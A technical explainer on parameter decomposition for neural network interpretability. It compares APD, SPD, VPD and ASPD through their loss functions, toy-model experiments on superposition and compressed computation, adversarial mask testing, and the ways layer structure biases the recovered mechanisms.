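L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |σ_c,l,m|^p

where s_c(x) is 1 if component c is among those kept and 0 otherwise, and D measures the difference between two outputs. The numbers σ_c,l,m are the singular values of component c's matrix in layer l, which give its strength along each of its independent directions. Training minimizes L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity, with β and α setting the weight of the last two.

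The simplicity loss approximates rank, the number of nonzero singular values, because gradient descent can't minimize a count. It uses the sum of the singular values' p-th powers, known as a Schatten norm, which is smoother and favours few nonzero values when p is below 1. With p = 0.9, the sum is 1 for a matrix with singular values (1, 0) and about 1.46 for a matrix of the same overall size with singular values (0.71, 0.71). Because the loss adds up these sums layer by layer, it depends somewhat on how a mechanism is spread over layers.

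### How finely to divide

Braun and colleagues derive these losses from the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best description of the data is the shortest. They imagine listing the components that each input uses. Naming one of C components takes log₂ C bits, and describing its state takes α bits per rank. Two rank-one pieces therefore take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components, or log₂ C + 2α bits as one merged component.

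Merging saves log₂ C bits whenever an input uses both pieces, and wastes α bits whenever it uses only one. It therefore pays if

log₂ C × (share of inputs that use both) > α × (share that use exactly one)

With 1,024 components and α = 10, two pieces should merge if the network uses them together on inputs more often than it uses them separately. A very large α keeps every component at rank one, and α = 0 merges the whole network into a single component. The researcher therefore decides how finely to divide the network by choosing α.

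We could count a bridge's I-beams and bolts as one part or as thousands, and the derivation doesn't fully settle how to count a network's parts either. It assumes that we need a separate number for each rank of an active component, but for the second run we only need to know whether the component is on.

Although APD works with parameters, its result also depends on choosing good inputs. Filan asked whether it would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one mechanism, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey said that it depends on what the car is supposed to do, and contrasted this with the engine and the brakes, which can be told apart because a driver often doesn't brake. He agreed that the inputs have to include cases where one mechanism is in use without the other.

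The method also has a loophole, which Braun and colleagues point out. Suppose every component except the last is a specialist network for one task, unrelated to anything in the original, and the last is whatever makes the components sum exactly to the original parameters. One specialist would be enough for any input, yet we would learn nothing from the components about the original network's mechanisms. Partly restoring the unused components would reveal the problem, because the output would change. Testing every combination is impossible, so APD relies on attributions as an approximate check. In some experiments, it also trains the second run to match some of the original's hidden activations.

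### Five features in two dimensions

The first test used the toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues had built in 2022. It squeezes five features into two dimensions and then tries to recover them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, with a value between 0 and 1. After training, the five columns point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

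If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the hidden vector is the first column of W. With columns of length 1, multiplying this vector by Wᵀ gives the scores 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The first score is the feature itself, and the rest are interference from the overlapping directions. Adding a bias b slightly below −0.31 and then applying the ReLU removes the interference.

On this input the network needs only the first column. If the other four columns were all zero, the scores would be 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the output would be the same. The natural mechanisms are therefore five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros everywhere else:

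Z_c = w_c e_cᵀ

where w_c is column c of W and e_c is the input direction for feature c. Each matrix has rank one, and the five add up to W. Their written directions crowd together in the two-dimensional hidden space, but as vectors in the ten-dimensional space of W's entries they are perpendicular, because no two share a nonzero entry.

Singular value decomposition can't find a separate component for each of the five features. W has only two rows, so its rank is at most two, and the method returns at most two parts. For a perfect pentagon, the two singular values are equal, so even those parts aren't unique. Whichever two parts the method returned, at least four of the five features would need both.

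APD found the five matrices. To measure accuracy, Braun and colleagues matched each column of W with the most similar column among the components. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. The average length ratio was 0.893, so the components were about 11% too short on average. In a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 0.935.

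Since the components still add up to W, the missing length must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the minimality loss rewards each component for reproducing some of the interference in the original network's outputs, and that each component therefore includes small amounts of other features' columns.

The result shows that a parameter method can separate more mechanisms than a matrix's rank. But training on the five-feature model was so brittle that Braun and colleagues had to compute its attributions from the components instead of the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Sharkey told Filan that they chose k by searching for values that recover the known mechanisms. That is a reasonable way to test whether a method can work at all, but it can't be used on a network whose mechanisms are unknown.

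### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The next test moved from storing features to computing with them. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. For every input it should return

y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

The inputs enter a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions, and the network reads its outputs along the same directions. The stream carries each x_i to the output. An MLP with 50 neurons has to compute the 100 ReLUs, a task that Braun and colleagues call *compressed computation*.

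A network could use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. For an input of 1, where the right answer is 2, it would return 2 for the first 50 functions and 1 for the others. The trained network instead returned about 1.6 for all of them and had a lower loss. It used several neurons to compute each function, and shared each neuron among several functions.

Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some usually stop being active during training. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used much the same neurons as the original network uses for that function. To check that the components were separate, they ran the model many times with a random half of the components missing. The error rose sharply when the missing half included the component for the active input, but otherwise the output hardly changed.

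The separation wasn't perfect, partly because of the choice of k. An average input has one active feature, but Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never have more active features than components. APD sometimes used the extra components to spread one function over several of them. Lowering k to 1 reduced this problem but caused more components to take on two functions completely.

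Another experiment split the same task over two layers of 25 neurons each to test whether components can cross layers. APD again found components for the individual functions, and these used neurons in both layers. It also made more mistakes, with more components handling two functions instead of one. Restricting every component to rank one in each layer almost entirely fixed this, since a rank-one matrix can't serve two separate functions. This restriction assumes that each mechanism is simple enough to be captured by a rank-one matrix in each layer.

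Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand. Each of its four on-off inputs switches on a different curve, and a separate group of ten neurons computes each curve, so the correct division is known. In the example they show, which they describe as cherry-picked, each component mostly captured one curve, but some weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes to the settings led to very different results. They suggest that a hand-built network may be harder to decompose than a trained one, or that the simplicity loss may penalize weights that are alone in a layer.

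### Whether fifty neurons compute a hundred functions

Networks can, in principle, compute more nonlinear functions than they have neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues construct a one-layer MLP that approximates the logical AND of every pair of its input features with fewer neurons than there are pairs. Braun and colleagues suspected that their own trained network might be doing something different, so they gave the task its own name.

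Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to an accident of the design. They had posted a first version in June 2025, and their supervisor was Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's inventors. The accident is that 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream aren't exactly perpendicular. Two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so when input 7 is 1, output 12 might receive a false 0.03 through the stream. The MLP can lower the loss by cancelling it. If W_E is the matrix that writes the inputs into the stream, the MLP's real target is

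ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The *mixing matrix* M adds a little of each input to the targets for the others.

Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent MLP directly on this target, so they could change or remove M. Without M, the MLP no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. The simple solution has an average loss of 0.0833 per active feature, because it ignores half of the functions and each ignored function adds a loss of 1/6 on average. Making M larger lowered the loss further, up to a point. When they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, its loss went straight back to that of the simple solution. So the network needed M to keep the better solution as well as to find it.

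The neurons' directions also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace that M determines. Weights built from M alone beat the simple solution, but by less than the trained network did. So Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully explained how the network works, but their experiments are strong evidence that its low loss doesn't come from computing 100 ReLUs.

This means there is no longer a good reason to think that the weights APD separated in its second test implement 100 nonlinear functions. The network does respond to all 100 inputs through shared neurons, and APD did separate the weights for one input from those for another. But the check on APD's answer is weaker, because Braun and colleagues judged the components by assuming the right answer was one mechanism per function. The two-layer version probably has the same problem, because it uses the same task and the same kind of random directions,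 although Bhagat and colleagues studied only one layer.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) had already cast doubt on part of the expected answer. It decomposed the same kind of network with a successor to APD. Both methods split the MLP's input matrix into 100 parts, one per input. APD also split the output matrix into 100 parts, but the successor treated it as a single rank-50 part that nearly every input uses. The paper concludes that APD's split of the output matrix was wrong and attributes the error to a poorly chosen k. A tuned method can apparently return the split its users expect even when a better one exists.

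Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the test by removing the stream's direct path from input to output, which eliminates M, and training on the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. Suppose one network makes an error of 0 on half the functions and 1 on the rest, while another makes an error of 0.8 on all of them. Squaring favours the first network, whose average is 0.5 against 0.64, but the fourth power favours the second, whose average is 0.41 against 0.5.

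The resulting network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was roughly 26 times lower than the best solution's among those the researchers considered without superposition. Each function uses a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve sets. To test whether the sets identify the functions, the researchers moved the activations from one input's neurons onto those of another input whose set was the same size. In every case, the network's highest output was then the one for the second input.

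Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can reproduce most of this network's performance with the neuron sets and three numbers, so it is a much better-understood target than the original. They plan to test parameter decomposition on it. Until someone does, the model with five features in two dimensions remains the clearest evidence that APD can separate mechanisms in superposition, although that model doesn't compute much with the features it stores.

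### Cost and tuning

APD needs a lot of memory and compute even on toy models, because each component is as large as the network. The MLP with 50 neurons has 100,000 weights, so 130 components contain 13 million numbers. For a language model with 124 million weights, 1,000 components would contain 124 billion. Braun and colleagues answer that components of low rank, confined to fewer layers, would need far less memory, and that training a sparse dictionary for every layer also takes a lot of compute. The second point is fair, but researchers had already trained such dictionaries on large language models, and nobody had shown that APD could run on one.

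Tuning is the more basic problem, since a version that needed less compute would still need the right k. Braun and colleagues had fewer difficulties with larger toy models, and hope that the sensitivity to tuning comes partly from heavy interference in very small ones. Bushnaq and colleagues were less optimistic. They reported that APD recovers known mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings and that it worked poorly with more than two layers.

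They also tried APD on the toy model of superposition with an extra identity matrix in the middle. This model is close to the example used to argue that parameter components resist splitting. The matrix should form one two-dimensional mechanism that almost every input uses, but APD failed to find the correct mechanisms. A fixed k is hard to choose here because an input with one active feature uses that feature's component plus the shared one, while k is an average set in advance. The argument against splitting may still be right, but the APD results don't demonstrate it. None of the tests included an attention head.

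Gradient attributions are also least trustworthy in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. It gives the first more than 99.99% of its attention, and a small change to either score has almost no effect, so the gradient is nearly zero. But removing the weights that produce the score of 10 would reduce the first token's share to 50%. A component that the output depends on heavily could therefore get a very low attribution and drop out of the top k. Sharkey told Filan that he wasn't committed to gradients and wanted a better measure of what happens when a component is missing.

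## Testing which parameters an input needs

The direct way to test whether the network needs a component is to ablate it, which means removing it and running the network again. A gradient only shows what would happen if the component shrank slightly, so it can miss a dependence that ablation reveals, as it does in the attention head with scores of 10 and 0.

Removing one component at a time isn't enough, because the effect can depend on which others are present. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, compares taking a network apart this way to Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. Two blocks may each be safe to remove only while the other stays. Two components can also cancel out, as when one adds 5 to an output and the other subtracts 5. Removing both then changes nothing, but removing only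 one changes the output. With 100 components, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try for every input, even without counting partial removals.

### Random masks

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025, samples these combinations at random. It also uses smaller parts than APD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one *subcomponents*:

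W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so SPD can still separate mechanisms in superposition. A matrix with 50 rows and 1,000 columns has 50,000 entries, but each of its subcomponents takes only 1,050 numbers to store. However, each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group the subcomponents of a mechanism that spans several matrices afterwards.

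Each subcomponent has a *causal importance* g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on each input x. If its importance is 0, we should be able to remove the subcomponent partly or completely, alone or with any other unimportant ones, without changing the output. If its importance is 1, the subcomponent has to stay intact, and if it is 0.95, we can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent.

Measuring these values directly would mean trying all the combinations, so SPD trains a predictor instead. Each subcomponent has its own tiny network, which receives one number, v_c · a, where a is the activation vector entering the matrix. From this it predicts g_c. SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and computes a mask:

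m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

It runs the network again with each matrix replaced by Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where m_c is the mask on subcomponent u_c v_cᵀ. A subcomponent with importance 1 always gets a mask of 1, while one with importance 0 can get any mask from 0 to 1.

The input weights of the absolute-value network form a matrix with one column, (1, −1), which splits into the subcomponents (1, 0) and (0, −1). On the input 3, a mask m on the second subcomponent gives the second neuron an input of −3m, which ReLU turns into 0 for every m, so that subcomponent has an importance of 0. A mask of 0.5 on the first subcomponent lowers the output from 3 to 1.5, so the first has an importance of 1.

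Training minimizes

loss = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_random + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ_c |g_c|^p

The first term penalizes any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, as in APD. L_random compares the masked network's output with the original's, and L_layerwise does the same with only one layer masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, so an importance stays high only if random removals would otherwise damage the output. Without this term, the predictor could set every importance to 1, and the masks would never remove anything.

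SPD therefore needs no k. The researcher still has to choose β₃, but Bushnaq and colleagues found the results much less sensitive to β₃ than to k. They also point out that if a subcomponent is wrongly marked as unimportant, training can correct this, since the subcomponent's mask is rarely exactly zero. In APD, training could not make this correction for a component left out of the top k.

### Better results on toy models

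On the toy models of superposition, SPD recovered the correct mechanisms almost exactly:

| Features and dimensions | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | Failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | Not reported | 1.000, 1.031 |

A perfect result would be 1 for both numbers. APD's components were too short. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to APD's simplicity loss, which penalizes the size of a component's weights. SPD penalizes only importance, so its penalty doesn't shrink the weights.

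The models with an identity matrix test the claim that parameter components resist feature splitting. SPD used only two subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity matrix, although more were available. Almost every input needs both, so they form a single mechanism, as expected. This is direct evidence for the claim, though in a very simple case.

SPD also decomposed a network that approximates 102 functions with 51 neurons across three layers. It found one subcomponent per function in each layer's input matrix, whereas APD had struggled at that depth. However, the result varied with the random seed, and Bhagat and colleagues questioned tasks of this kind.

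One result did look like feature splitting. When β₃ was too large, SPD broke a rank-50 output matrix into about 100 pieces, many with small importances. In a May 2026 post, Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a mathematical bug that allowed importances to fall below zero. Fixing the bug largely removed the extra pieces.

### A lookup table made of parameters

Removing all the unimportant components at once and checking the output a single time isn't enough, though it would be much simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample that takes the loophole in APD to its extreme, with one specialist component for every data point. Each specialist produces the right output on its own data point and counts as important only there. A last component, which never counts as important, makes the components sum to the original weights.

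The decomposition uses one component per input and reproduces every output, but it is only a lookup table. Someone could build it without looking inside the network, and it would not help with a new input.

For the absolute-value network, with 3 and −3 as the only data, one such decomposition is

(1, −1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (−1, 0, 1, 0) + (1, −1, −1, 1)

The first component returns 3 for the input 3, the second returns 3 for the input −3, and the third is the remainder. The output is correct whether we keep only the component for the current input or all three. Yet the decomposition misdescribes the network, which handles negative inputs with its second neuron rather than its first.

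Other combinations of components expose the error. Suppose the input is 3 and we keep its component but also restore the one for −3. The weights become (0, 0, 2, 0) and the output falls to 0, although restoring a supposedly irrelevant component should change nothing. Testing with random masks would quickly reveal this.

### Merging explanations of single inputs

The stricter test also allows a researcher to combine explanations. Suppose input x₁ needs the set of components S₁ and input x₂ needs S₂. Any member of S₂ that isn't in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so adding it should leave the output on x₁ unchanged. The same holds the other way round:

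f(x₁; S₁) ≈ f(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂; S₂) ≈ f(x₂; S₁ ∪ S₂)

Merging both sets therefore gives one network that works on both inputs. The correct components of the absolute-value network, (1, 0, 1, 0) for 3 and (0, −1, 0, 1) for −3, merge into the original network. The lookup table's components instead merge into (0, 0, 2, 0), which returns 0 for every input. In principle, someone could keep merging until the explanation covered a whole behaviour, and eventually the whole network.

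Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested a related prediction on a four-block language model. Their method finds only the subcomponents that a chosen set of inputs needs. They ran it on the prompt "import numpy as", on "import pandas as", and on both together. If explanations merge properly, the joint run should find roughly the same subcomponents as the separate runs. Of the joint run's 77 subcomponents, 69 had a close match in at least one separate run: 18 only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run and 32 in both. This is encouraging, but the test compares subcomponents rather than running the merged network, and the two prompts are very similar.

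Using so few inputs makes training more likely to produce a lookup table. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applied SPD to a small transformer and to GPT-2 Small on two sentences, warns that training can write new computation into components that the chosen data don't use. Vigouroux and Sharkey also train on ordinary text to guard against this. When they left out the ordinary text and the remainder of the weights, the subcomponents still reproduced the two chosen completions, but removing any subcomponent seriously disrupted predictions on other text.

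### Masks chosen to do the most damage

Testing with random masks can miss rare failures. Suppose the output breaks only when 20 particular masks are all below ½. That happens about once in a million random draws, so it would barely change the average loss. A search that follows the gradient to increase the loss could find the failure much faster.

This is the main idea of adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published online in May 2026. VPD keeps the random masks and adds a second set, found by changing each r_c in whichever direction increases the error. It keeps r_c between 0 and 1, so the search can't alter a subcomponent with importance 1. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the search as a stress test of the subcomponents and of the predictions of which ones matter.

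Starting a new search for damaging masks on every batch of text would take too much compute, so training carries the masks over from one batch to the next and improves them three times per batch. The masks may get stuck, which would make the loss look better than it should, so Bushnaq and colleagues run a fresh search with more steps for evaluation.

They also trained a version without the damaging masks, keeping all other settings the same. It predicted text worse, especially when masks removed most of each unimportant subcomponent. In their May 2026 post, they say the adversarial search seemed important for finding which subcomponents a prediction needs. They argue that this casts doubt on other methods that search for small subnetworks using only random removals or by removing as much as possible.

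VPD makes two other important changes. One is an exact remainder for each matrix:

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The causal importance of Δ is always 0, and the masks can remove any fraction of it, from none to all. When every mask is 1, the subcomponents and Δ add up to the original matrix exactly. But training also requires the output to be preserved when Δ is removed, so leaving a needed mechanism in Δ raises the loss. A separate penalty keeps Δ small.

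The other change addresses a weakness of rank-one pieces. In the absolute-value network, the input matrix (1, −1) already has rank one, so SPD could leave it whole. The matrix would then be important on every input, whereas if SPD split it in two, each input would need one of the pieces. The total importance is the same either way, so SPD's loss doesn't favour the split. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in real decompositions, where some subcomponents did one job when their reading was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

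VPD therefore makes frequently needed subcomponents more expensive. If s_c is the total of |g_c|^p over a batch, the extra cost is proportional to

Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

In a batch of eight inputs, half of them negative, the penalty for the undivided matrix is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Splitting it into two pieces that each matter on four inputs lowers the penalty to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a more frequently used subcomponent must be described more precisely, because any error in it affects more outputs. They arrived at the formula largely by experiment and aren't confident that it is the best choice.

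The complete loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under damaging masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Total causal importance | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that many inputs need | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | The size of Δ | 10,000,000 |

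The coefficients differ greatly in size because the terms do. During training, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4, so the penalty gradually comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use. VPD no longer requires guessing k, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually requires extensive tuning of the importance coefficient and of the learning rates for the subcomponents and the adversarial search.

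### How much robustness to demand

Requiring a network that computes in superposition to pass every possible test is too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.3 in size, which is small compared with a real signal of 5. But an adversary could remove the 500 or so negative contributions and keep the positive ones, creating an error of about 5. By the strict definition, many of those circuits would count as important, even though the network barely uses them.

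Bushnaq and colleagues want the search to find systematic faults rather than exploit this kind of noise, so in evaluation they make it use the same r values for every text in a batch. The signs of the noise differ from text to text, so r values that make the noise add up on one text should mostly fail to do so on the others. A real fault in the decomposition would tend to affect many texts at once.

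The published decomposition withstands a short search but not a long one, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer about how much robustness is enough. They suggest starting from the removals that someone might want to make. For example, a developer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. This choice would be very unlikely to line up the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would probably misbehave only on that text.

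Vigouroux and Sharkey's editing experiment is a small example of this practical standard. In a 12-block model, they removed the subcomponents specific to completing "import numpy as" with "np", or those specific to the pandas completion. The model lost that completion, and its predictions on other text barely changed. They describe these short memorized sequences as relatively easy targets.

The practical standard is reasonable for editing but less helpful for merging explanations into an account of the whole network. Merging restores large sets of subcomponents at once, and nobody knows in advance which sets will matter. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for merging. A failure found after a long search is also hard to interpret, since it could come from a real fault or from harmless noise.

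The test can also be too lenient. Suppose a network has two mechanisms for the same task, and either one is enough. Labelling only the first as important passes every test, because the output is right whatever happens to the second. The importance penalty is lower than if both were labelled important, so the explanation leaves out the second mechanism. Vigouroux and Sharkey raise this concern about their own method and note that nobody has resolved it for full decompositions either.

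Mechanisms that every input needs cause a different problem, since removing one always does damage. Bushnaq and colleagues agreed, in a reply to a reader of their May 2026 post, that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use at every token of every text.

### Activations in a parameter method

The subcomponents are pieces of the weights, but the predictor uses activations to predict which ones an input needs. SPD's predictor used only the number v_c · a for each subcomponent. SPD's inventors suspected that this might not be enough, because later layers can determine whether a contribution matters. For instance, a later layer may cancel the effect of a subcomponent that responds strongly to an input.

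VPD's predictor is much more powerful. It is an eight-layer transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 of the language model's weight matrices, 27,648 numbers per token, and predicts the importance of 38,912 subcomponents. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that it has roughly 540 million weights, compared with about 28 million in the matrices it helps to decompose.

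The predictor can also use tokens that come later in the text, which the language model can't do. This helps because the weights that record a character's sex when a story first mentions her may matter only if a pronoun follows. But it also means that an importance value describes what was needed for the finished text, and the predictor doesn't explain why.

A predictor this large could do some of the computation itself, by choosing whichever subcomponents happen to give the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues say that if training used the importance values directly as masks, it could easily achieve almost perfect outputs without necessarily capturing more of the network's computation. This is another reason to vary the masks, because the predictor can then choose which subcomponents have to stay but can't rely on the others being absent.

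Parameter decomposition therefore still uses activations, but for a different purpose than a sparse autoencoder does. An autoencoder's latents have to reconstruct the activations, including any structure that later layers ignore, whereas VPD uses activations to predict which weights the output depends on, then tests the prediction by removing the other weights. VPD learns to make these predictions from particular data, so they could be wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

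*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) links weight components to activations much more closely. Its method, ASPD, learns one sparse set of latents that both reconstructs the residual stream and switches rank-one weight components on and off. It trains the active components to reproduce the weight matrix's own output instead of using an error signal from the end of the network. It drops VPD's ablation losses and the requirement that the components add up to the original weights.

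The comparison of the methods used a single matrix from each of three language models. A language model was given four texts that activate a component and one text that activates a different component, and had to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | VPD with the local training signal | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 43% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 25% | 62% |
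| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 24% | 57% |

VPD performed close to chance on the two larger models. Removing its components from the weights also affected the intended features no more selectively than removing random components, while ASPD was 6.7 times as selective as random on Qwen3-8B. Cao and colleagues tested the ablation and parameter losses, which had mixed effects on VPD and generally worsened a transcoder-like version of their own method.

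These results seriously challenge the claim in Bushnaq and colleagues' post that parameter decomposition is more or less ready for larger models. They are less decisive about VPD as its inventors use it. That version decomposes all the matrices together and needs careful tuning, so a rival team's run on one matrix may understate how well it works. The scores also don't measure whether the output is preserved when arbitrary combinations of components are removed. ASPD doesn't require this, so it has no direct protection against components that are readable and reproduce the matrix's output on familiar data but divide the computation differently from the original weights.

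## How layers come back into parameter decomposition

A vector in parameter space can combine weights from any layers, but a decomposition method also needs a rule for preferring some vectors to others, and that rule can depend on the layers. APD favours components whose matrices have low rank. Rank is a property of a single matrix, and the architecture determines where one matrix ends and the next begins. Two components that do essentially the same computation can therefore have different ranks if one occupies a single layer and the other spans several. In their January 2025 paper, Braun and colleagues say they want a method that doesn't depend on how a network spreads an algorithm over its layers, but conclude for this reason that layers are still "slightly privileged" in APD.

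### The same function in one layer or two

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that a layer reads the residual stream along v and adds the result along u:

x ← x + u(v · x)

If v · x is 3, the layer adds 3u. Another network has two layers, each of which does half as much:

x ← x + ½u(v · x)

The first of these layers adds 1.5u. Since u is perpendicular to v, v · x stays at 3, so the second layer also adds 1.5u. The two networks give the same output for every input, so it would be natural to say that they contain the same mechanism.

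APD's measures of simplicity give different values for the one-layer and two-layer versions. The one-layer version has a single singular value of 1, so its Schatten penalty, APD's smooth substitute for rank, is 1. The two-layer version has a singular value of ½ in each layer, so its penalty is 2 × (½)^p = 2^(1−p).

| Measure | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Summed rank | 1 | 2 |
| Schatten penalty, p = 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
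| Schatten penalty, p = 0.9 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Schatten penalty, p = 1 | 1 | 1 |

An even split over L layers has a penalty of L^(1−p), which for ten layers and p = 0.5 is 3.16.

Setting p to 1 removes the difference, but the penalty then stops approximating rank. A rank-two matrix with singular values (½, ½) gets the same penalty as a rank-one matrix with singular values (1, 0). The penalty sums powers of singular values regardless of which matrix they come from, so any p that discourages extra directions within a matrix also discourages extra layers.

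Even at p = 1, the penalty depends partly on how the network implements a function. One component of the absolute-value network is (1, 0, 1, 0). Doubling its input weight and halving its output weight gives (2, 0, ½, 0), which computes the same function but has a penalty of 2.5 instead of 2.

APD can't change the network's weights, so it can't avoid the higher penalty by moving a mechanism into one layer, but it can reduce the penalty by assigning some of the weights to the wrong component. With p = 0.5, a weight of 0.1 that is alone in its layer adds √0.1, or about 0.32, to its component's penalty. If another component already has a strength of 1 along the same direction in that layer, assigning the weight to that component instead adds only √1.1 − 1, or about 0.05.

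Braun and colleagues suggest that this may be why APD misplaced some weights in their hand-built network, though that network was also unusually hard to tune. Despite this bias, APD found components with neurons in both layers of a trained toy network.

### Units confined to one matrix

The more scalable successors to APD depend more heavily on layers. Bushnaq and colleagues use rank-one subcomponents in SPD, and these are already as simple as a separate simplicity loss could make them, so SPD doesn't need one. VPD uses the same units. Each subcomponent is still formally a vector in parameter space, but it is zero for every weight outside its own matrix, so no single subcomponent can represent a mechanism that spans layers.

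Bushnaq and colleagues chose these units, which need less compute, because they expected most mechanisms to have low rank and occupy few layers. Braun and colleagues cite theoretical work on computation in superposition that gives this some support. It suggests that a network can hold many mechanisms without interference only if they have low rank or occupy few layers. If trained networks are like this, a preference for local units would do little harm. But the crosscoder results suggest that at least some features persist or develop over many layers, so we can't safely assume that mechanisms stay within one layer.

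In the invented example, the one-layer version needs one subcomponent and the two-layer version needs two. Removing either half would change the output, so both have an importance of 1, and the importance penalty is twice as high. Changing p makes no difference here, since 1 to any power is 1. The penalty depends on whether the network needs a subcomponent and not on its size, so when a mechanism is split into weaker pieces, each piece still gets the full penalty. APD's penalty, by contrast, rose by only 7% at p = 0.9.

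This could cause a decomposition to drop a weak mechanism because the network spreads it over several matrices. Suppose losing a mechanism would raise the reconstruction loss by 1.2 times the penalty for one important subcomponent. If the mechanism occupies one matrix, keeping it gives a lower total loss. If it is split evenly over two, keeping both halves incurs twice that penalty, so the total loss is lower when both are treated as unimportant.

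### Grouping subcomponents afterwards

In SPD's toy models it was obvious which subcomponents belonged together, so Bushnaq and colleagues left the grouping implicit. With VPD, they introduced an explicit algorithm that groups subcomponents based on description length.

The algorithm first rounds every causal importance to 0 or 1, with a default cutoff of 0.01. A group counts as important at a token if any of its members does. The algorithm then looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

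cost = Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens at which group i is important, and r_i is the group's rank, summed over all its matrices. Naming one group takes log₂ k bits. The term α r_i represents the machinery someone has to inspect to understand a single prediction, weighted by α.

Every subcomponent starts as its own group. At each step the algorithm calculates how much every possible merger would change the cost, then picks one at random, strongly favoring the best few. The randomness helps it avoid getting stuck with an early merger that only looked good at the time. It continues until one group remains, then returns to the point where further mergers stopped lowering the cost.

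For two equally common subcomponents and a large k, merging lowers the cost if

α < (q / (1 − q)) × ½ log₂ k

where q is the share of one subcomponent's important tokens at which the other is important too. With 1,024 groups and α = 10, q has to exceed two-thirds. This is the same trade-off that Braun and colleagues derived for APD, now applied after training.

The two halves of the invented mechanism are always important together, so the algorithm merges them whatever α is. With the same settings, each use of the mechanism takes 40 bits to describe when the halves are separate and 30 when they form one group, compared with 20 for the one-layer version. Clustering recovers the right unit in this case, but the mechanism still counts as more complex than its one-layer equivalent because r_i again adds up the ranks of the individual matrices.

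A more serious limitation is that the algorithm only compares importances at the same token. In the "green door" example, the head that continues the sequence uses its query weights at the latest "green" and its key weights at the earlier "door". These weights work together every time, but may never be important at the same token. The algorithm would then calculate q = 0, which gives no basis for grouping them. Many mechanisms that cross layers probably cross tokens as well, and the algorithm would tend to leave their parts ungrouped.

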